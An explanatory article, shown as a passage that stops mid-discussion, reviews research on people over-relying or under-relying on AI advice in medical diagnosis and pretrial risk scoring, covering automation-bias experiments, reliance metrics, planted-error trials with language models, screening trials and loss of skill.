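# Over-reliance on AI recommendations in medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing, and the demand for explanations

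## Automated recommendations, trust and over-reliance

Over-reliance on an AI system means following its advice when the advice is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and control rooms. It now matters in hospitals and courts because doctors and judges receive automated recommendations, which are scores, classifications or texts that a computer system gives to the person who makes the final decision. Many writers blame over-reliance on opacity, which means that people who work with a system or are affected by its results cannot find out why it produced its output. They propose explanations as the solution.

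A radiologist may think a woman's routine mammogram looks normal while a program gives it a high probability of cancer. The radiologist must then decide whether to call her back for a biopsy. Similarly, a judge may have to decide whether a man arrested for burglary waits for trial at home or in jail, when his file contains a score that rates him at high risk of missing his court date. In both cases a system advises, a professional makes the decision and is responsible for it, and a third person bears the consequences. The woman may have a needless biopsy or go home with a tumour, and the man may lose his job while in jail even though he would have come to court.

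### What the systems take in and what the professional sees

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin. Its developers train it on a large collection of already diagnosed images, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. The radiologist sees only a label such as "suspicious", a percentage and perhaps an outline around part of the image. Unless the developers have added other data, the classifier has no access to the patient's complaints, her family history or what a doctor can feel by touch.

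A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The best-known American instruments are COMPAS, sold by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use when deciding on pretrial release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, list age, criminal history, pending charges and employment among the typical inputs. The PSA uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated their weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Equivant discloses little about COMPAS, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it also arrived at something close to a weighted sum. Most of the instruments courts use are therefore AI only in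 a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working instrument that uses modern machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

A COMPAS report gives the judge scores from 1 to 10, labelled low, medium or high. The PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, with a separate flag for violence. Each category reflects a probability, and somebody had to choose where "high" begins. That choice depends on values as much as statistics, because lowering the threshold puts more harmless people in the high category, while raising it leaves out more future offenders.

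Researchers usually measure how well risk scores predict reoffending by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the instruments rank roughly three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. A judge may catch some of these errors because she can consider things that no instrument records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But she can also be swayed by things that have little bearing on risk, such as the defendant's manner in court or her own fatigue. When she departs from a score, an observer cannot tell whether she is correcting it or adding noise.

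A doctor can paste a case history into a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. She can adopt part of the answer or let it change the questions she asks next, which makes "following the advice" harder to define than it is for a score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI systems. They point out that the output of generative systems often has no fixed correct answer to check it against, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures of reliance on it. The established measures come from tasks in which people accept or reject a definite answer.

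### The early studies of automation

The vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation, which they linked to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They used *disuse* to mean neglecting automation that could have helped, and *abuse* to mean designers and managers automating a task without regard for the effect on the people left in charge of it. They added that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

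They argued that disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of patients who have a condition and 5% of those who do not. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, there will be 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. It is reasonable for a nurse to learn from this to ignore the alarm, but she will eventually miss a sick patient. Her error is now called under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong.

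*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that established the idea of automation bias. It compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes an experiment with the same design. Eighty students each completed eight "flights" of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

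The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). For six other events, the aid gave a prompt that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts (65%). Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It covers two kinds of error. Skitka and her colleagues used "error of omission" for missing an event that an automated aid did not announce, and "error of commission" for acting on a false prompt from the aid.

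According to the abstract of the 1999 article, participants without automation outperformed those with a highly reliable aid. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events Skitka reports 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it. Participants with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. People can therefore over-rely badly on a system and still do better with it than without it. Whether the system is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do. In a cockpit or a cancer clinic, one error caused by over-reliance may do more harm than many of the errors the system prevents.

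The design also made it unusually easy for the researchers to tell which responses were right, because the students had gauges that never erred. A radiologist who doubts a classifier can check it only against the image and her own training.

Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

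Complacency is a narrower idea than automation bias and means lax monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. In 1995, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for a day or more before it ran aground. They had no false instruction to obey and simply did not check. Complacency readily explains such errors of omission, but errors of commission can also arise in other ways. A person may skip the cross-check, make it but discount the result, or look at the contradicting gauge without taking it in.

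Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause, and assuming the wrong cause invites the wrong remedy. They wrote that organisations tend to respond to such errors with training or new procedures, which do not address every mechanism involved. Another experiment in Skitka's report, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, supports this. Adding a second crew member, telling students to verify every prompt, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to how often they followed false prompts or missed events. Explicitly teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.84 of six under normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. It is therefore safest to use "over-reliance" to name an outcome, a wrong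 decision that the person would have got right alone, without assuming its cause.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers separate trust from reliance, and the pilots who shut down an engine on evidence they themselves called insufficient show why. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, which they measure by whether the decision follows it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Each can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer who distrusts his adviser but still concludes that the advice is his best option. Someone else may trust an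 adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendation. Differences in stated attitude therefore account for about 18% of the variance in behaviour.

Skitka's students showed a similar pattern. Those with the aid underrated it, guessing that it announced events reliably about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its false prompts. Within this group, however, students who guessed that false prompts were more common followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more (0.66). These figures are rough because there were only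 39 students. Still, if a hospital surveys its doctors and finds them sceptical of a new system, it cannot assume that they will catch its errors.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on advice when they should, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a sequence in which the person makes a first decision, receives the advice and then makes a final decision. They leave out the cases in which first decision and advice agree, because if the person then sticks to that answer nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself. Two ratios cover the rest:

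- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person holds firm ÷ all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice.

AI reliance and self-reliance are both scored from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the system scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A score below 1 on AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a score below 1 on self-reliance indicates over-reliance.

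In an invented example, a doctor judges whether each of 200 scans shows disease. After each judgment she sees the system's answer and may change her own. She keeps her answer when the system agrees with it.

| First judgement and advice | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | Keeps her answer | 140 |
| Only the system right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
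| Only the doctor right | 20 | Holds firm in 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 176 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. Alone, she would have been right in 160 cases (80%). The system is right in 170 (85%), and together they are right in 176 (88%). She under-relied on the system 6 times. She over-relied on it 8 times, so 8 patients whom she had judged correctly at first received a wrong answer. With perfect discrimination, she would have been right in 190 cases (95%), all but the 10 that both she and the system got wrong.

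Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the system together do better than either does alone. The doctor passes that test despite her 8 over-reliances. However, the test weights all errors equally, which suits a benchmark better than a clinic. If her 8 over-reliances were all missed tumours and her 24 gains were all biopsies avoided, few patients would call her reliance appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could judge appropriateness on ethical grounds instead.

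Real results can look very different from the example. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, lay people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in about 72%, so their main failing was under-reliance. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. That is a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, and a person who sees so many errors has good reason to distrust the advice.

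The ratios can also move in opposite directions, so either one alone can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance (how often people took up good advice) than explanations that showed only the weight of each feature, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

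Researchers have not settled on one definition of over-reliance. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten followed an older scheme that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake beforehand. Ten used the ratios, and two used a third scheme that sorts cases by whether the technology's influence was helpful or harmful. The same person's over-reliance rate can differ between definitions. The doctor in the example ends up with the system's wrong answer in 18 of the 30 cases in which its advice is wrong, so her rate is 60% on the older scheme. On the ratios it is 40%, because she abandoned a correct judgement in 8 of the 20 cases she had first judged correctly. The second rate better measures the system's effect on her decisions, because she would have made the other 10 errors without it. The participants in 20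 of the 22 experiments were lay people, so typical values from this literature are weak evidence about radiologists or judges.

### Agreement and reasonable error

Hospitals and courts seldom record a first judgement, so they can usually count only how often the final decision matches the advice. A high match rate is not enough to show rubber-stamping, because two competent judges looking at the same evidence will often agree. The doctor in the example ends in agreement with the system in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, but she would have matched it in 150 cases, or 75%, without seeing its answer.

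A colleague with the same first judgements might also switch in 32 of the 50 disagreements, but without being able to tell when the system is right. He switches 16 times when it is right and 16 times when it is wrong. His agreement rate is again 91%, but his relative AI reliance is only 0.53, his relative self-reliance is 0.2, and his final accuracy is 80%, the same as he would have achieved alone. Neither the agreement rate nor the switching rate distinguishes him from the doctor who gained eight percentage points from the same advice, because both rates are the same for the two doctors. Raees and Papangelis make this objection to both measures, each of which was reported in 8 of their 22 experiments.

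Even with complete data, the ratios have another problem. They classify decisions by outcome, but a person can have good reason to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this usual standard outcome-graded reliance. They imagine a task on which a person has been right 60% of the time and the system 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the system, but if the system then makes one of its rare errors, her decision counts as inappropriate under this standard. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the same standard, relying on the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though no one could have told the applications apart.

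Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately when she follows the system in cases where she can expect it to do better than she would. In the 200-case example, the system is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements. A doctor who knows this and has no other information does best to follow it every time, although she will be wrong in the other 20. Those 20 cases are over-reliance by the outcome-graded count but not by the strategy-graded count.

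Schemmer and colleagues distinguish an AI system's random errors, which follow no pattern, from its systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise. When the errors are random, the person does best to follow whichever of the two performs better on average. She can improve on that policy only if she can tell some of the system's errors from its successes, so judging case by case helps when the errors are systematic. Fok and Weld compare this to photography. Automatic exposure works well in most light but fails in snow, so an experienced photographer overrides it there. A radiologist might similarly learn that a classifier does badly on images from one old scanner.

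The strategy-graded standard is fairer to the professional, who has to decide before anyone knows the result. It is also harder to apply, because it requires a sound estimate of how accurate the system and the person are on cases like the current one. Few doctors know their own error rate on a given kind of scan. Fok and Weld concede that if the estimate is bad, a person can follow the standard and still lower the joint accuracy.

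Both standards are harder to apply in court than in medicine. Suppose that "high risk" means a 35% chance of a new offence and that the estimate is exactly right. Of 100 defendants with this label, 65 will not reoffend, yet the score is not wrong about any of them. Any error lies in reading "high risk" to mean that a defendant will reoffend. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist should have accepted the classifier's result, but when a judge follows a high score and jails a man until his trial, nobody can learn what he would have done if released.

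## How doctors respond to wrong diagnostic advice

In most experiments, doctors given wrong diagnostic advice do much worse than doctors given correct advice. Whether it matters that the advice comes from a computer is less clear, since doctors may follow a mistaken colleague just as readily. The amount of harm in ordinary practice is also uncertain, because a system that is sometimes wrong may still prevent more errors than it causes.

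### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which covered how to write prompts and evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and could also consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Half the doctors had the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

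The trial's public registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the muscles tire quickly. The planted advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited as evidence an electrical test of her muscles that appeared nowhere in the case file.

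Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for a sensible list of possible diagnoses, for the evidence on each side, for the choice of the most likely diagnosis and for the next steps. Participants given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. On the choice of the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

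The raw difference between the overall scores is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted effect of 14.0. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group somewhat stronger, so the adjustment uses a statistical model to estimate what the gap would be if the groups were alike in the characteristics the model includes. The wider adjusted gap suggests that the doctors who received flawed advice had a slight advantage on those characteristics, and would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. The adjustment also raised the effect on the most likely diagnosis from 14.4 points to 18.3. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the main effect runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

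Both the raw and the adjusted figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw drop on the flawed cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than the headline figure.

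However, not all of the 14-point gap is over-reliance in the strict sense of giving up a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice. A doctor who follows the flawed advice widens the gap even if she would have missed the myasthenia gravis on her own. The trial had no group that worked without AI and did not record doctors' first judgements, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is harm from bad advice and how much is the missing benefit of good advice.

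The results also don't show that the training was useless. Every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse.

### The same advice from a human expert

Another objection to the trial, from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, is that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague may also settle on the wrong disease and then look for findings that fit it. If so, the trial measured how doctors respond to misinformation in general, and its design could not isolate "automation bias" as the cause.

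A further control group would separate the two accounts if its members read the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believed that a specialist had written them. If their scores fell less than those of doctors who believed the text came from ChatGPT, the automated source would explain part of the drop. If the scores fell equally, the objection would stand. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), lists only two groups, both with access to GPT-4o.

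Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already made this comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so than radiologists. Each participant saw eight cases with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

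Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a computer had produced it, but this did not stop them from following it. The pilots who shut down an engine on a warning they considered insufficient also acted against their stated views.

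Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were susceptible, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all the wrong advice they received. Each doctor saw only two inaccurate suggestions, so these figures are weak evidence about any individual. Some doctors would also have missed the diagnosis without advice, but this experiment didn't measure how many because it had no group without advice either.

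*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a more recent randomised study with similar results. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from.

The objection therefore has good support, although a test on one set of eight X-rays could have missed a small difference. But it concerns the cause of the errors and does not reduce the harm to patients. The experiments also deliberately removed practical differences between a colleague and a computer. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may present its answer first and lead them to search for confirmation. Doctors can also question a colleague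 and hear how sure he is. A fault in a widely used program can mislead doctors in every hospital that has bought it, whereas a colleague's blind spot affects the patients of one department.

### When the patients' recoveries contradict the system

The doctors in these experiments never learned whether their diagnoses were right. In practice, doctors often find out how their patients fare, so they might notice that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, with 223 doctors in two experiments.

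The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", using a drug still under development. An AI system had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because both kinds of patient had the same chance of recovery. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

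| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

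In the first experiment the drug worked, but the doctors withheld it from 44% of the patients labeled "low sensitivity", which reduced each one's chance of recovery from 70% to 20%. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but the doctors accepted the false classification and gave the drug to most of the "high sensitivity" patients. They also rated its effectiveness well above zero for all patients.

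The first experiment suggests one way a false label can come to look true. A doctor who treated patients at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. The difference comes entirely from her own decisions, because she gave an effective drug to fewer patients in the second group. To discover this, she would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. She would have very few cases for the untreated comparison, because she would have left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

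But this cannot be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctors did, so the doctors' choices could not make one group look healthier than the other. The ratings still differed by about 20 points. The doctors also had plenty of evidence from the "low sensitivity" group that the drug did nothing, since on average they treated 11 of these patients and left 19 untreated.

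In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the doctors how reliable the AI classification had been. The doctors rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average, after seeing 60 patients whose recoveries did not support it. Doctors who rated it as more reliable did not follow it significantly more, and neither did doctors with a more favourable attitude to AI in general.

The doctors may have had good reason to follow the label, which weakens the case for calling their behaviour a bias. They knew nothing about the disease beyond the label, and nobody had said that the system was experimental. Hospitals train doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that these doctors may have been doing so. A strategy-graded standard judges people by whether they had good reason to expect the system to do better. By that standard,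 following the label was sensible for the first few patients but became harder to defend as the recoveries accumulated. The doctors' final ratings are more troubling than their treatment decisions, because following protocol does not explain why they misjudged how well the drug had worked.

The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human source. In an earlier study by the same team, the participants were anonymous internet users and the researchers did not present the classification as the work of AI, but the results followed the same pattern. This gives some further support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since the labels seem to have misled people whether or not AI was named as the source. It also suggests that a medical degree gives little protection against wrong labels in an unfamiliar task.

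### Experience with the task

Experience with the specific task does seem to help. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up these ratings. The first 10 were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

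The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that monitored only those cases would not have seen how much the groups differed when it was wrong.

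A smaller experiment found that false AI marks did not change how often very experienced readers rated scans as unremarkable. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Some of the marks were false and pointed to harmless features. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because this design compares bad advice with no advice, it comes closer to measuring over-reliance than those of Dratsch and Qazi. But the numbers are tiny, and only some of the 20 scans had false marks.

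The results of Gaube and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Radiologists resisted bad advice on X-rays more often than doctors from other specialties did. Within each specialty, however, none of the characteristics measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible, although radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the protocol for a follow-up trial of a warning signal, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) predicted that less experienced doctors would show more bias. This had yet to be tested, and their first trial, with 22 doctors in each group, was too small to settle the question. The safest conclusion is that expertise in reading a particular kind of image reduces the danger, but seniority alone may not.

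Experts also have trouble with findings that a system misses. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Skitka and her colleagues called this kind of mistake an error of omission. It may be harder to guard against than a false alarm, because a false mark at least gives the reader a place to look.

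Doctors accepted wrong computer readings long before the current systems. Many electrocardiographs, the machines that record the heart's electrical activity, print a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of traces that computers had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians usually overruled the computer, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Dratsch's radiologists went wrong far more often, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

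The high error rates in these experiments are another reason to be cautious about their results. In the Dratsch experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Qazi trial half of one group's recommendations were. Most systems in clinical use are much more accurate, but some are not. Sánchez describes a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could easily tell how inaccurate the program was.

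### Where assisted doctors do better

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each one. Sánchez summarises the trial's three main analyses, the last of which covers the completed trial. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

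A higher detection rate could hide over-reliance if radiologists found more of the cancers that the system marked but overlooked those it did not mark. Many of the overlooked tumours would later come to light as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, as the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The researchers could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse by this measure, within the margin they had set, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

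These results are compatible with the experiments with planted errors, because Dratsch and his colleagues studied the effect of wrong advice, while the Swedish researchers studied a whole population for whom most of the advice was right. Skitka's students likewise missed more of the events on which their aid failed but gave more correct responses overall. In the Swedish trial, assisted radiologists may have missed some tumours that an unassisted radiologist would have caught, but they detected a larger number that would otherwise have been missed. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Nor did it measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so part of the gain in detection may be worth less than it appears.

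Doctors may fail to use good advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 doctors who practised or were training in internal, family or emergency medicine. A randomly chosen group had access to GPT-4, and the others had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

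Under-reliance is an obvious explanation, but the trial did not test it. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts and received worse answers than the researchers did. The evidence of under-reliance is more direct in radiology, where Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI advice less weight than it deserved.

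Other doctors have made better use of such models. Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, reports an American trial with 70 doctors in which those who used conventional resources scored 75% on average, those who received the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who received it as a second opinion scored 82%. Doctors who see the AI's answer first are more exposed to its errors, as Gaube and colleagues feared, but they also benefit more when it is right.

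There is also some evidence that doctors do not simply copy what a language model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The study is valuable because it took place in a real clinical setting, but nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the result cannot show how the doctors would have responded to bad advice.

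Sánchez suggests that the benefit depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. She can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much reasoning as reaching it unaided. This would explain why radiologists in Sweden gained so much and the doctors with GPT-4 so little. It does not fit every result, because a doctor can check a mark only if she knows what a harmless feature looks like. Inexperienced readers accepted false marks on brain scans that they could have inspected just as easily.

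### Loss of skill

Doctors who work with AI for months may also do worse without it. This harm is separate from over-reliance, because the doctor has no advice to follow when the error occurs. The two may share a cause, however, if doctors stop looking carefully once they have a system to help them.

The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise this rate. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another with 1,058 patients it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

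Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

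The study cannot establish that the Polish doctors lost some of their vigilance, though they may well have. The researchers did not assign examinations to AI at random, so the patients examined without it after AI was introduced may have differed from the earlier ones. Seasonal changes or other trends at the four centres could also have contributed to the result. Even if the loss was real, three months is too short to show whether it would deepen, level off or disappear once the doctors noticed it.

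A Norwegian study from 2026 did not find the same decline. According to Life.hu, researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no marked change in their unassisted performance. The study covered more than three times as many examinations as the Polish one but fewer doctors, and the number of doctors matters most for judging whether the result would hold for others. Together, the two studies do not settle whether routine use of AI weakens this skill. The answer matters most to hospitals where the AI may be unavailable or whose doctors also work elsewhere without it. Patients whose doctors are using AI may still be better off than before it was introduced, because the gains with AI in the randomised trials were larger than the decline without it in the Polish study.

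### Liability and the incentive to defer

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system also has to consider what will happen if she is wrong. Sánchez explains that malpractice law defines negligence as a departure from the customary standard of care, but there is no settled custom yet for using AI. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

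An experiment with 282 mock jurors suggests how a jury might treat a radiologist who makes an error while working with AI. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist when he had read the scan once, and 53% still did when he had read it twice. A second reading therefore offers some legal protection, and it may also catch errors. But it takes time, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time.

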